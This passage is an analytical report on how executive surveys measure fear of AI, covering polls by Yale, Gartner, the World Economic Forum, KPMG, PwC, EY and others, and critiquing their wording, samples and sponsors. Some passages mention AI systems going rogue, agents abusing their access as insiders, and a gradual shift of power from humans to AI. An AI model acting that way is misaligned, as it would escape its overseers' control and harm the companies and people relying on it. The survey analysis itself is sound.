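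Most likely, some CEOs were sincerely worried and others gave a quick answer to a question that had been in the newspapers all month. The published results can't show how many were in each group. Asking for a probability and a reason, and asking again once the headlines had changed, would have helped to tell them apart.

### Whether Yale asked again

Yale does not appear to have published results from repeating the extinction question at any of its summits between 2024 and 2026. The institute releases only some of its poll results, so it may have asked the question again privately. Yale's published polling therefore cannot show whether CEOs have become more or less afraid of extinction since 2023.

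The published polls have covered other subjects. Chief Executive reported votes at the June 2024 online summit on the regulation of social media and online platforms. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024) again mainly covers business uses, such as software that helped the grocery chain Kroger halve checkout times, along with AI's demand for energy and the difficulty of measuring its financial return. The closest either account comes to discussing catastrophe is a warning from Anne Neuberger, then a US deputy national security adviser, that companies should test AI and build in safeguards before using it to run water systems, pipelines and railways.

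In June 2025 the institute asked CEOs whether hype about AI had led to overinvestment. *Dizzying deal delirium* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) reports that 60% said no and that the other 40% were concerned and believed a correction was imminent. CEOs who thought companies had invested too much did not necessarily expect a crash soon, so this wording may again be stronger than their answers. The article also mentions CEOs' "safety fears" but gives no figure for them. Sonnenfeld and Henriques themselves cited Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly", and imagined a widely used model "going rogue" and damaging financial markets or national security systems.

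Later polls had less to do with catastrophic AI risk. Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) describes a September 2025 survey of 70 executives about White House policies, including tariffs and health care. If the summary in AllMind AI's *66% of U.S. Companies Plan Staff Cuts or Workforce Freeze Next Year* is accurate, 66% of executives at a Yale conference at the end of 2025 planned to cut their workforce or keep it the same size in 2026, and companies gave AI as one of the reasons. Sonnenfeld's spring 2026 articles on AI for Fortune covered managing AI agents, the loss of entry-level jobs and the large number of AI bills in the United States.

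The questions that Yale did ask don't establish a trend of growing disillusionment with AI, because they measured different beliefs. In 2023, 13% of the CEOs called the opportunity from AI overstated, and in 2025, 40% thought that hype had led to overinvestment. A CEO can believe that AI will be enormously valuable and also that investors are paying too much for it.

Even if the extinction question were repeated exactly and both polls were random samples of 119 CEOs, the second result would have to differ from 42% by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A different guest list could also change the result by itself.

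## Where executives rank AI among the risks they face

Few organisations other than Yale have asked executives whether AI could destroy humanity. Most surveys ask them to rank AI against other risks, such as recession, inflation or cyberattacks. AI now comes near the top of several of these rankings. Whether that reflects any fear of catastrophe depends on the question and the list of risks in each survey.

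### Polls about losing control

The closest counterpart to the Yale poll is Gartner's survey of 114 CIOs on its Peer Community, an online forum where technology managers exchange advice. The write-up is undated, but Gartner must have run the survey after 30 May 2023, because one question quotes the extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety published that day.

Gartner asked the CIOs how worried they were that people could lose control of AI as it advanced during their lifetimes. Half were only slightly worried, and about 40% were more worried. The question did not define losing control, so a CIO could have been thinking of a system that resists being switched off, or of a company that no longer knows which AI tools its staff are using.

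Gartner reported that 81% of CIOs had at least some concern about AI as an existential threat, including 72% who were slightly or moderately concerned. It summarized this as few CIOs worrying about the threat. That summary is fair if most of the 72% were only slightly concerned, but poor if most were moderately concerned, and Gartner did not publish separate figures for the two groups.

Gartner also asked the same CIOs whether they feared that AI would cause unemployment. About 46% had a slight fear, 27% a moderate one, and only about 6% a stronger one. The equivalent share for the existential threat was 9%. Those last two shares represent roughly seven and ten CIOs, so the difference is too small to mean anything by itself, and the two questions used different wording. Still, strong concern about an existential threat was at least as common in this group as strong fear of mass unemployment,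 a far more common topic in surveys of executives.

The CIOs were also mostly optimistic, with about 69% expecting AI to have a positive influence on humanity overall and 11% expecting a negative one. Since 67% agreed with the statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, at least 36% must have both agreed and expected a positive influence. At least 58% agreed with the statement but were no more than moderately concerned themselves. These views are consistent, because a small chance of extinction is enough to justify agreeing.

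More recent surveys of executives have come no closer to asking about catastrophic AI risk. In Boston Consulting Group's *AI Radar 2026* (2026), 41% of respondents chose "lack of control or understanding of AI decisions" from a list of concerns, down seven points from the year before. That option also covers ordinary problems, such as a bank executive being unable to explain why a model refused somebody a loan.

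In September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI and warned that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it, as Compton and Lachter (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. Polls published since then have questioned other groups. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable models. No pollster appears to have published an equivalent survey of executives by early December, so it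 is unclear whether the warnings changed executives' views.

### How a list becomes a ranking

The organiser of a risk survey writes a list of risks and a question that specifies what is threatened (the world, a country or a company) and usually over what period. Respondents pick a few risks or score each one, and the organiser ranks the risks by number of picks or average score. The list, the question and the ranking method can each move AI up or down without anyone's opinion of AI changing.

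Four surveys from 2025 and 2026 show how much the choices differ. The World Economic Forum runs two of them, and Allianz runs a third, the Risk Barometer. The fourth is the yearly C-Suite Outlook from The Conference Board, an American business membership organisation, which based *AI and the C-Suite* on it.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject and period | Method | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
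| Global Risks Perception Survey | 1,302 leaders and experts, 38% from business | The world in 2026 | Pick one of 33 risks | 8th (4%) |
| Same survey | Up to 1,105 of the same people | The world over two years | Score each risk from 1 to 7 | 30th (average 3.50) |
| Same survey | Up to 1,105 of the same people | The world over ten years | Score each risk from 1 to 7 | 5th (average 5.28) |
| Executive Opinion Survey | Over 11,000 business leaders | Their own country over two years | Pick five of 34 risks | In the top five in 20 of 116 economies |
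| C-Suite Outlook | 771 CEOs, among 1,732 executives | Their own business in 2026 | Pick from a list of societal, demographic and technological factors | 1st on that list (30.3% of CEOs) |
| Allianz Risk Barometer | 3,338 risk specialists | An industry they know well | Pick up to three risks | 2nd (32%) |

### Eighth, thirtieth and fifth

The Global Risks Perception Survey gave the same AI item three very different ranks, including eighth for 2026 and 30th over two years. That drop looks odd because it seems to mean that the danger will fade almost at once. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents saw AI's harms as still distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. Either view would explain why the item ranked 30th over two years, but not why it ranked eighth for 2026.

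The difference in method probably explains some of the gap. For 2026, the Forum counted votes for a single risk, and about 50 of the 1,302 respondents voted for AI. For the longer periods, it averaged everyone's scores. A risk that alarms only a few people can rank high in a vote but low in an average, which includes everyone else's low scores. The votes were also thinly spread. Geoeconomic confrontation, such as tariffs and sanctions, came first with only 18%, and the risks in seventh to tenth place each had 3% or 4%, so a few dozen votes separated a place in the top ten from a place well outside it.

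Averages are a poor way to detect fear of extinction, because the people who have it are likely to be a minority with an extreme view. AI's ten-year average of 5.28 could mean that nearly everyone chose 5 or 6, or that a third of respondents chose 7, the highest score, and the rest averaged about 4.4. Even the full spread of scores would not show how many respondents feared extinction, since someone who expected mass unemployment could just as easily choose 7.

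The Forum's survey gives some evidence of what respondents had in mind. It showed each of them ten randomly chosen risks and asked which others, up to five, each one was likely to trigger. The Forum used the answers to map 13 risks connected with AI, including unemployment, inequality, misinformation, cyber insecurity, online harms, surveillance and crime. The map does not include war, infectious diseases, or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the listed risks closest to the ways AI might kill very large numbers of people. It leaves out links that fewer than a quarter of respondents made, so some may well have connected AI with weapons or war. Most seem to have been thinking about jobs, information and online security.

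The report's chapter on AI covers similar ground, with long passages on job losses and people losing their sense of purpose, and one on military mistakes. It calls loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies", but it mainly describes a "creeping, structural shift of power from humans to AI", in which people hand over one task after another until they have little influence left. Depending on how far it went, this shift could count as an existential risk even if nobody died. However, the Forum wrote the chapter with help from outside experts, and the survey had no separate item for loss of control, so the ranking does not measure how many respondents shared the concern.

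The same survey also asked respondents to describe the world's technological outlook over the next ten years. The question was not about AI alone. The options ran from "calm", with a negligible risk of global catastrophes, to "stormy", with such catastrophes looming. Eighteen percent chose "calm" or "stable", which describe the risk as negligible or low, so about 82% chose an option that put it at moderate or higher.

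An alarming headline about that result would be misleading. The mildest of the remaining options, "unsettled", combined a moderate risk of catastrophe with "some instability", so a respondent who expected nothing worse than more hacking could have chosen it because of the instability. Respondents also gave technology better ratings than the other four categories. Nearly three-quarters chose one of the two gravest options for the environment.

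News reports misstated both the change in AI's ranking and who took the survey. On the Forum's ten-year list, AI rose one place, from sixth in the previous survey to fifth in the one run in August and September 2025. Brewer and Handley wrote that it had moved from 30th place "as of last year" to fifth in the latest rankings, but both places come from the 2025 survey. AI ranked 30th on the two-year list and fifth on the ten-year list, so respondents expected it to do more harm by 2036 than by 2028, relative to the other risks. Entrepreneur's headline, *This Is the No. 1 Thing 1,300 Business Leaders Are Worried About*, described all the respondents as business leaders, but only 495 of them worked in business.

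The United Nations surveyed a similarly broad group of 1,300 people in 155 countries for its own Global Risk Report. It found that concern about AI and other new technologies, including the concentration of power, "rose sharply", but this result cannot be taken as the opinion of executives either.

### What executives chose for their own countries

The Forum's Executive Opinion Survey, which ran between March and June 2025, does question business leaders, and on a much larger scale. When they chose the five biggest threats to their own countries, AI came first in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam, second in Ghana and Saudi Arabia, and in the top five in 15 other economies, but it did not make the top five in the remaining 96. The Forum also surveys chief risk officers separately.

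American executives ranked AI fourth, behind an economic downturn, declining health and misinformation, according to Risk & Insurance's *Business Leaders Elevate Social and Technology Risks Alongside Economic Concerns*. British, French and Japanese executives left it out of their top five. Australian executives ranked "frontier technologies" such as quantum computing and biotechnology fourth but also left AI out of their top five, which suggests that a general fear of technology was not driving the answers.

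These rankings cover threats over only two years, so they are almost useless for measuring fear of extinction. A CEO who told Yale in 2023 that AI could destroy humanity in ten years could sensibly have chosen inflation and four other familiar problems when asked in spring 2025 about threats up to spring 2027. AI's absence from the top five in 96 countries does not mean that executives there thought it harmless.

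National rankings are also based on small samples. If the 11,000 or so answers were spread evenly, each economy would have had about 95 respondents, and a few of them could decide whether AI ranked fourth or seventh. The Forum combines countries by averaging their ranks, so a small economy counts as much as a large one. In its report, AI ranked as high as fourth, for South-Eastern Asia.

The same averaging kept AI out of the top five risks for the G20 group of large economies, even though it ranked in the top five in Germany, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, the United States and South Korea. *G20 executives see downturn risk rising as social, tech threats close in* (Araullo, 2025) lists the G20's leading risks as an economic downturn, poor public services and social protections, a lack of jobs or economic opportunity, inflation, and misinformation.

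Misinformation was new to the G20's top five, and some of the concern about it was probably concern about AI. The president of the insurance broker Marsh Specialty, a partner in the survey, told Araullo that false information was helping "bad actors" to operate more widely as companies rapidly adopted AI. An executive worried about faked videos could have chosen the misinformation item, the AI item or both. The list also has separate items for unemployment, cyber insecurity, cyber warfare and online harms, all of which AI could make worse. The AI item covers almost any harm from AI, but it loses votes to items that describe particular harms. Its place in the ranking could overstate or understate concern about AI, and it shows very little about which harm the executives feared.

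### AI as a risk to the business

The Conference Board's anonymous survey, which executives answered in October and November 2025, asked the even narrower question of which factors could hurt the respondent's own business in 2026. Tonello reports in *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026* that 30.3% of CEOs chose AI, as did 37.8% of the wider group of senior executives and 39.2% of board members.

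AI ranked first, but only on a list of societal, demographic and technological factors, which included political polarisation, changes in what consumers buy and climate disruption. Political uncertainty, shifts in public policy and AI regulation were on a separate list of governance factors, so the survey does not show that CEOs considered AI the biggest risk to their business overall. About 70% of them did not choose AI even on the list where it ranked first.

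Tonello attributes the result to companies adopting AI faster than they could manage it. Returns were uneven, staff lacked skills, and rules on AI and data kept changing. Tonello gives no percentages for these reasons, so they may be the organisation's interpretation of a one-word option, "AI". The Conference Board likewise describes the risks as a mix of regulatory compliance, operational problems, workforce disruption and reputational damage. In its quarterly survey, CEOs' main worry about AI was investing too little or too much, according to Inc. Arabia's *60 Percent of CEOs Fear AI More Than War*.

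The differences between industries support this interpretation. Executives in finance, software, communications and professional services were more likely to see AI as a threat to their business than those in manufacturing, healthcare or construction. A simpler explanation for this pattern than fear of human extinction is that AI can already do much of the work that banks and law firms sell, but much less of the work on a building site. Software and finance executives were also more worried about automation as a staffing problem. Extinction would be as bad for a construction company as for a bank, so fear of it would produce this pattern only if bankers believed in the danger more than builders did. They might, since they use AI more and may follow the news about it more closely.

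Answers also varied by region. In the United States, 38% of CEOs chose AI, ahead of political polarisation at 31% and trust in government at 25%. CEOs in Asia were more concerned about changes in consumer buying. The figures would probably have varied less between regions if CEOs had mainly been thinking about a danger to all of humanity, although American CEOs had also seen more news about extinction than most.

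The gap between CEOs and board members is harder to interpret, and two possible explanations both concern how companies are run. Directors might worry more because they oversee a company's risks but have less control over its AI projects, or CEOs might play down problems they are responsible for.

Allianz's Risk Barometer also concerns business losses, and its AI result has received the most attention of the four. BriefGlance's *AI's Meteoric Rise Reshapes Global Business Risk Landscape in 2026* (2026) calls AI's move from tenth to second the fastest rise in the barometer's history. The record is less impressive than it sounds because the label changed that year. Risk specialists worried about AI had to choose "new technologies" in 2025 but could choose AI by name in 2026.

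Cyber incidents stayed in first place with 42%, and this item also overlaps with the AI item. Michael Bruch, who runs Allianz Commercial's risk consulting, said AI was "supercharging" cyber threats. A respondent who feared that criminals would use AI to break into a company's systems could have chosen either item, or used two of their three choices on both.

Allianz also asked respondents to weigh AI's benefits against its risks for their industry. Nearly half thought the benefits were greater, and about a fifth thought the risks were. This is consistent with 32% ranking AI among the three most serious risks, because a technology can be worth having and still be one of the most likely sources of lawsuits and failed projects. It would be strange for someone who expected AI to destroy humanity to say its benefits were greater, though a few may have considered only their industry, as the question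 asked.

When Allianz asked risk specialists which extreme "black swan" event might plausibly happen within five years, 51% chose a geopolitical conflict that paralysed global supply chains.

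## What consultancy surveys find about AI risk and governance

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest accounting and advisory firms, regularly survey chief executives and also sell them advice on AI. Their questionnaires cover AI in more detail than the risk rankings do, with questions about what makes it hard to introduce, what dangers it creates for the company, and whether managers and boards can control it.

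KPMG's yearly CEO Outlook surveys the heads of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. EconoTimes' *African CEOs Report Rising Cybersecurity Investment Amid Growth Risks* (2026) gives the sample and dates of the 2026 edition. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *AI rośnie i rośnie ryzyko. Cyberbezpieczeństwo to numer jeden dla globalnych prezesów* (2026) reports the top threat in that edition, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*, describes the American results. KPMG (2026) also ran a shorter "pulse" survey in the United States. PwC (2026) had the largest sample of CEOs. EY-Parthenon, EY's strategy consulting arm, published its findings in May in *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026).

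| Survey | Respondents | Fieldwork | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, global, 2025 | 1,350 CEOs in 11 countries | 5 August to 10 September 2025 | Issues in bringing AI into the company | Ethical challenges 59%; data readiness 52%; lack of regulation 50% |
| KPMG, global, 2026 (EconoTimes; Rzeczpospolita) | 1,400 CEOs | 11 August to 21 September 2026 | Threats to growth | Cyber and data security came first |
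| KPMG, US, 2026 (Lichtenberg) | 400 CEOs | Published October 2026 | Challenges in rolling out AI | Cybersecurity 56%, ahead of ethics, data readiness and cost |
| KPMG, US pulse, 2026 | 100 CEOs | Not given | Top factor in the company's prosperity over three years | Pace of AI innovation and risk management 60% |
| PwC, 29th survey | 4,454 CEOs in 95 countries and territories | 30 September to 10 November 2025 | Exposure to a significant financial loss within a year | Cyber risks 31% highly or extremely exposed |
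| EY, May 2026 | 1,200 CEOs in 21 countries | March and April 2026 | Up to two main risks to the business within a year | Geopolitics 56%; AI shares an option with other technology |

None of these results concerns human extinction, or an AI disaster on the scale of a war or a pandemic.

### What CEOs mean by ethical challenges

KPMG's online report calls the 59%, 52% and 50% "key issues to navigate", while KPMG (2025), a press release from the firm's Chinese branch, calls them "significant reservations". A CEO who expected to tidy up some customer data before launching a chatbot would accept the first description but probably not the second. Neither document includes the survey question, so it is hard to tell which description is closer to what the CEOs meant. *Insurance CEOs bullish on growth but flag cyber as top constraint*, an article in the trade magazine Insurance Business, gives a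 third description, reporting that KPMG considered ethical challenges the single largest obstacle to adopting AI.

The three shares add up to 161%, so CEOs must have been able to name several issues. That made 59% easier to reach than the 32% for AI in Allianz's ranking, where respondents could choose only three of all the risks facing an industry. The 59% also isn't evidence that ethics worried the CEOs more than other business problems did. Economic uncertainty was the top threat in the same survey.

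KPMG's advice to insurers suggests that "ethical challenges" means problems much more ordinary than human extinction, though the phrase could in principle include it. The firm urged insurers to keep an inventory of their AI models and to be able to explain the models' decisions, to keep their customers' trust. Jacques Cornic, who leads KPMG's insurance work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, spoke of risks to "policyholders or employees". An insurer that wrongly refuses claims because of a faulty model harms people, and this is also an enterprise risk because the insurer ends up paying for it.

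In the 2026 American results, cybersecurity came ahead of ethics. CEOs may not have become less concerned about ethics, since the earlier figure covered 11 countries and KPMG doesn't say whether cybersecurity was on that list. The 2026 concerns were mainly about attacks on the company. Lichtenberg reports that 78% of the American CEOs gave AI-powered social engineering (tricking staff into handing over money or passwords) and targeted attacks as a reason for spending more on security, and 73% gave the data and privacy risks of their own AI agents. The order also varies by industry. *Bank CEOs bullish on growth as regulation becomes top threat* (Martin, 2026) reports that bank CEOs put regulation first.

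The pulse survey's 60% is harder to interpret, because "the pace of AI innovation and risk management" combines an opportunity with a precaution. A CEO excited about new products and a CEO afraid of lawsuits could both have chosen it. With 100 respondents, the figure would have a margin of error of about 10 points even if KPMG had sampled CEOs at random. The press release from KPMG (2026) says that CEOs are "accordingly" increasing investment in cybersecurity, which 67% were doing. The two totals show only that at least 27 of the 100 CEOs gave both answers. KPMG did not publish a cross-tabulation, which would show whether the CEOs who chose the AI factor were more likely than the others to spend more on security.

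One item in the pulse survey comes close to the question of losing control of AI. Eighty percent of the CEOs were concerned about "AI agent insider threats". KPMG does not define the term. It suggests an agent abusing its access to company systems, as an employee might, but it could equally mean a criminal hijacking an agent or an employee using one to steal. The item also did little to separate worried CEOs from calm ones, because 91% were concerned about data and privacy risks from agents, 91% about AI-assisted malware and 89% about AI-assisted phishing. The question seems to have recorded whether a CEO had any concern at all, as nearly every CEO does about cyber risk.

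### Risks within the next twelve months

PwC asks CEOs how exposed their company is to a significant financial loss from various threats in the year ahead. For cyber risks, 31% answered "highly" or "extremely", up from 24% a year earlier and 21% the year before that. For technology disruption, 24% gave one of those answers, according to PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026). That category includes AI, but it would also cover other disruptions, such as a publisher losing readers to a rival's better app.

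PwC also asked CEOs which question concerned them most. By a clear margin, they chose whether they were transforming their business fast enough to keep up with technology, including AI. The most common worry about AI in the largest of these surveys was therefore moving too slowly with it.

In PwC's report, 66% of CEOs said their company had experienced "trust concerns" to at least a moderate extent over the past year. These were doubts among customers, investors or employees about the company, on topics such as "AI safety", data privacy, transparency and climate change. The report gives one figure for all the topics together, so concerns about AI could account for most of the 66% or very little of it.

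EY's wording is available in more detail. It asked for "the most significant risks to your business over the next 12 months" and allowed up to two answers from eight options:

- political tension and conflict between countries
- swings in the wider economy
- "technology disruption, including AI-related risks"
- cyberattacks and breaches of private data
- interruptions to trade or supplies
- too few skilled staff
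- unpredictable rules and government policy
- difficulty in raising money.

More than half of the CEOs (56%) chose geopolitics, double the 28% in September 2025, when executives were most concerned about access to talent and about technology disruption and AI. EY attributes the change to the conflict in the Middle East. Because each CEO could choose only two risks, AI could have lost votes to geopolitics even if CEOs were just as worried about it. As in Allianz's ranking, CEOs worried about AI-assisted hacking could have chosen either of two options. EY noted growing concern that advances in AI could overwhelm existing cyber defences, but the ranking has no separate option for this.

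### Who answered, and who did not reply

These surveys sample different kinds of CEOs. Every respondent to KPMG's 2025 survey ran a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and a third ran companies with more than $10 billion. In PwC's survey, 30% of the companies had revenue of $100 million or less, and 60% were privately owned. PwC also weights its global figures by the size of each country's economy, so CEOs in the United States and China count for much more than CEOs in Ghana. When the World Economic Forum averages national rankings, it does not weight them by the size of the economy.

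Sample sizes vary just as widely. One round of the joint Fortune and Deloitte CEO survey had 69 respondents, so one CEO changing an answer would move a result by 1.4 percentage points. The margin of error for a random sample of that size is up to 12 points. For 4,454 CEOs it would be about 1.5 points, though weighting the responses would increase it.

These margins do not account for people who declined to answer. KPMG, PwC and EY report how many people responded but not how many they approached. By contrast, INSEAD, a business school based in France, contacted 62,870 alumni for its 2023 survey and received 1,207 replies, a response rate of 1.9%. The respondents' top worry about AI was misuse.

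At that rate, a small difference in response rates between groups can change the result a lot. Suppose that a third of the alumni were seriously worried about AI, and that 3% of them replied but only 1.5% of the others did. INSEAD would have received about 630 replies from each group, for a total slightly above the actual number, and half of the respondents would have seemed worried. The opposite bias is just as possible, if alumni who were building AI businesses were keener to reply. In the extreme case, a view held by half of the respondents could be held by anywhere from 1% to 99% of the people contacted.

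The ranking of the worries is probably more reliable than their size. People with strong feelings about AI in general may have been more likely to reply, but this would favour misuse over other dangers only if people worried about misuse were especially keen to answer. That is possible, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

Misuse ranking first also suggests that business people can think beyond their own company's projects when a survey's questions allow it. It doesn't show that they feared a catastrophe, because misuse can mean anything from a forged invoice to an engineered pandemic. It also includes the AI-assisted phishing that worried 89% of respondents to KPMG's pulse survey, where the victim would be the respondent's own company. Also, not all INSEAD alumni are executives.

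A response rate of 2% looks bad, but readers can calculate it. The consultancies' rates could be higher or lower, and a firm that recruits from a panel of people who already agreed to take surveys may not have a comparable figure.

### What executives say about their own controls

In KPMG's 2025 survey, 76% of CEOs said their organisation was ready to integrate AI through robust governance, and 89% were confident that boards could handle the adoption of advanced technologies to drive growth. At least 35% of the CEOs, or about 470 people, said that their governance was ready and also named ethical challenges as an issue, assuming everyone answered both questions. Both can be true, since a hospital with excellent rules on AI still has to decide which patients a model should put first. But the 76% is a self-assessment by the people responsible, and not many CEOs would say that their own company's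 governance wasn't robust.

Another KPMG survey is less reassuring. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that only 20% of organisations still experimenting with AI felt confident managing its risks, compared with 49% of those KPMG calls AI leaders. KPMG takes the gap to mean that governance gets stronger as AI becomes part of everyday operations.

Two other explanations fit the same figures. Companies that were already confident may have expanded their use of AI faster, or managers who have invested heavily in AI may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they can't control it. To tell these explanations apart, KPMG would have to follow the same companies over several years and preferably also count their AI incidents.

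CEOs can feel safe from a risk that is already affecting companies in their country, as PwC found with cyber risk. Only 16% of British CEOs considered their company highly or extremely exposed, against 34% of German CEOs, although British companies continued to suffer regular and well-publicised attacks. PwC advised CEOs to revisit their assumptions. The answers to KPMG's 2026 survey are similarly hard to interpret. Worldwide, 66% of CEOs said their organisations were keeping pace with AI developments or ahead of them, but only 14% of the 176 African CEOs said so. African companies may be further behind, or their CEOs may have been franker.

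People closer to the AI systems seem to be less satisfied. EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and concluded that companies were deploying AI and autonomous systems faster than they were building controls, despite growing risks from reputational damage, security problems and "shadow AI", the tools that staff use without approval. Jackson and McLain (2026), in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, call this a "confidence gap". Both work for EY, which sells help with closing such gaps and so has an incentive to find weak controls, much as CEOs have an incentive to report strong ones. Companies may be responding. In a survey of 2,131 senior leaders in 20 countries, *KPMG survey finds AI shift to governance & security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that organisations expanding their use of AI were paying more attention to governance, security and financial oversight.

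PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) questioned about 600 directors of American public companies. Directors named AI as the leading challenge to their boards' abilities, and PwC concluded that boards were still developing the skills, information flow and oversight they needed to govern it. Yet 81% considered cultural fit with the board very important in choosing a new director, while 27% said the same of specialist expertise in areas such as cybersecurity or AI.

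Directors had also become more critical of one another's expertise. Among the 299 who were asked why a fellow board member should be replaced, 39% cited insufficient expertise, up from 21% of 332 the year before. That 39% is about 117 people, or a fifth of everyone surveyed, and they were not necessarily complaining about AI. The comparison with KPMG's CEOs is also imperfect, because those CEOs came from 11 countries and the question mentioned business growth. A board that is good at approving profitable AI projects might still be poor at noticing when one is going wrong.

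According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if its costs exceeded approved limits. A company with detailed policies and a well-informed board might therefore still be unable to stop an AI system within a few days. However, the question was about overspending, and a security team might shut down a dangerous system in minutes without waiting for the budget process. A previous round, described in Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026), found that finance chiefs' main concerns about AI governance included transparency, managing risks and uncertainty about costs.

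CEOs' answers about AI spending also suggest limited control. In a later EY survey of 1,200 CEOs, only 16% said they had detailed, real-time information on AI costs and high confidence in the return (Neely, 2026, *EY-Parthenon CEO Outlook*). Another 56% said they had reliable information on most of the costs and reasonable confidence in the return.

*Audit partners concerned about AI risks* (Cohn, 2026) reports on a Center for Audit Quality survey in which partners at audit firms ranked technology disruption and competitive pressure from AI among the top risks facing companies. Auditors see companies from outside, although the companies pay them. The ranking is about companies' prospects more than their controls.

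All these checks compare one group's opinion with another's. A stronger test would compare a CEO's answer with the company's own records, such as its list of AI systems, internal audits and incident log. None of these surveys does that, so the 76% is best read as the share of CEOs who believe, or want to appear to believe, that their governance is adequate.

### Why the questionnaires leave out catastrophe

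Consultancies ask executives about other risks that no company can control, such as wars and oil prices. This weakens the explanation that they don't ask about AI catastrophe because their surveys are meant to help managers, who can't control whether one happens. PwC asked about geopolitical conflict, tariffs, economic volatility and climate change. EY's respondents ranked geopolitics first, and 46% said that sustained energy price shocks would expose their business to significant headwinds.

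The explanation works better if it is about whether companies can respond to a risk instead of whether they can control it. A manufacturer can't prevent a war, but it can find new suppliers, save cash or postpone an acquisition, and EY asked which of these things CEOs were doing. Nothing a manufacturer could do would help it through human extinction, which is a good reason to leave extinction out of a business survey. That reason doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes, because a company can prepare for an epidemic or a month without payment systems, whether or not AI is the cause.

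The short time frames probably account for more. PwC and EY asked about the next 12 months, and KPMG's question about prosperity covered three years. At the Yale summit in 2023, only 8% of CEOs thought that AI could destroy humanity within five years. A one-year question can still capture concern about a slow danger like climate change, since 42% of the CEOs PwC surveyed said they were at least moderately exposed to a significant loss from it. But storms and floods already cost companies money every year, and a question about losses will tend to miss a catastrophe that has never happened.

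The other explanation is commercial. KPMG published a long list of AI dangers and EY warned that controls were falling behind, so the simplest version, that firms selling AI services avoid alarming their customers, is clearly wrong.

It is more plausible that the firms concentrate on dangers they sell remedies for. KPMG's American chief executive, Tim Walsh, called the cyber risks in old computer systems "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for the firm. PwC follows its findings with recommendations and says that responsible AI programmes reduce the number of incidents. FT Longitude, which ran the EY survey, is the Financial Times Group's "specialist research and content marketing division". The Irish Examiner's *Irish chief executives prioritise AI but face challenges on delivery* (2026), an article about KPMG's Irish results, was labelled as sponsored content.

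However, firms that offer audit, tax, consulting and deal advice sell a remedy for almost everything a CEO worries about, so commercial interest could explain nearly any list of business risks. Comparing sponsors is a better test, and commercial interest does not separate those that ask about extinction from those that don't. Gartner sells advice to technology managers and asked them about an existential threat, though only in a small poll on its online forum. The Conference Board, a membership organisation, ranked AI as a risk without asking about extinction. Yale, which was not selling AI services to the CEOs it surveyed, asked about extinction once and doesn't seem to have published a repeat.

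Business surveys ask about near-term losses to the respondent's company, regardless of who pays for the survey, and that focus is enough to exclude catastrophe. The sponsors' interests are more likely to affect which near-term risks get the most space and how the firm describes them. Walsh was willing to discuss catastrophic risk in person. Lichtenberg reports that Walsh was more optimistic than leaders who think it will take a disaster to put checks on AI, because he believed some developers were already pacing their releases over safety concerns. Some business leaders evidently do talk about disaster, but the published surveys don't measure how many.

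### The case for the sponsors

The sponsors can argue that a survey should ask people about things they know. A CEO knows the company's budget, its recent security breaches and whether anyone has checked its AI models, but usually has no special knowledge of the danger AI poses to humanity. Asking CEOs about that danger anyway can cause confusion, as Yale's 42% figure did.

They can also point out that nobody else is likely to pay for interviews with 4,454 CEOs in 95 countries and territories. The firms publish their dates and sample sizes, repeat many questions each year, and report results that seem bad for their own business. More than half of the CEOs PwC surveyed had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reports that only 9% of the American CEOs KPMG surveyed said current AI models had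 transformed their organisation.

Publishing those disappointing results conflicts less with a consultancy's commercial interests than it seems to, because companies that have gained nothing from AI are natural customers for advice on it. PwC's report says that tangible returns require strong foundations, including formal processes for managing AI risk. Walsh told Fortune to "discount the percentages" in his firm's workforce results, though he agreed with their direction.

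The argument about knowledge is stronger, but the firms apply it selectively. KPMG asks CEOs every year how confident they are in the global economy, though the head of a life sciences company is unlikely to be an expert on it. It asks because CEOs act on their confidence whether or not it is justified, and they could act on their beliefs about AI too.

The argument also applies only to questions about the fate of humanity. CEOs do know how their own company would cope if an AI system that thousands of businesses relied on failed or turned harmful. EY has already asked a similar question about companies' ability to absorb disruption across critical suppliers, infrastructure and operating networks, and 42% said they would struggle if the disruption was prolonged and significant. A few added words could make an AI provider the source of the disruption.

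## Why worried executives keep adopting AI

In February 2026, the CEOs of large American companies ranked AI as the top risk to their industries for the first time. In the same survey, the share planning to raise capital spending rose from 22% to 35%. CEOs in a 2023 Yale survey showed a similar mix of worry and enthusiasm. 42% thought AI could destroy humanity, but 87% did not consider its opportunity overstated, and 71% said their own business invested too little in it.

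These answers would conflict if the CEOs feared something that buying less AI would prevent. Most of them probably didn't.

### The Conference Board's quarterly survey

The Conference Board surveys CEOs every quarter with the Business Council, an association of chief executives. The February survey ran from 3 to 16 February and had 142 respondents (*US CEO Confidence*). According to Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026), 60% named AI or new technology as a top concern, and it had never come first since the Board began asking about it in 2024.

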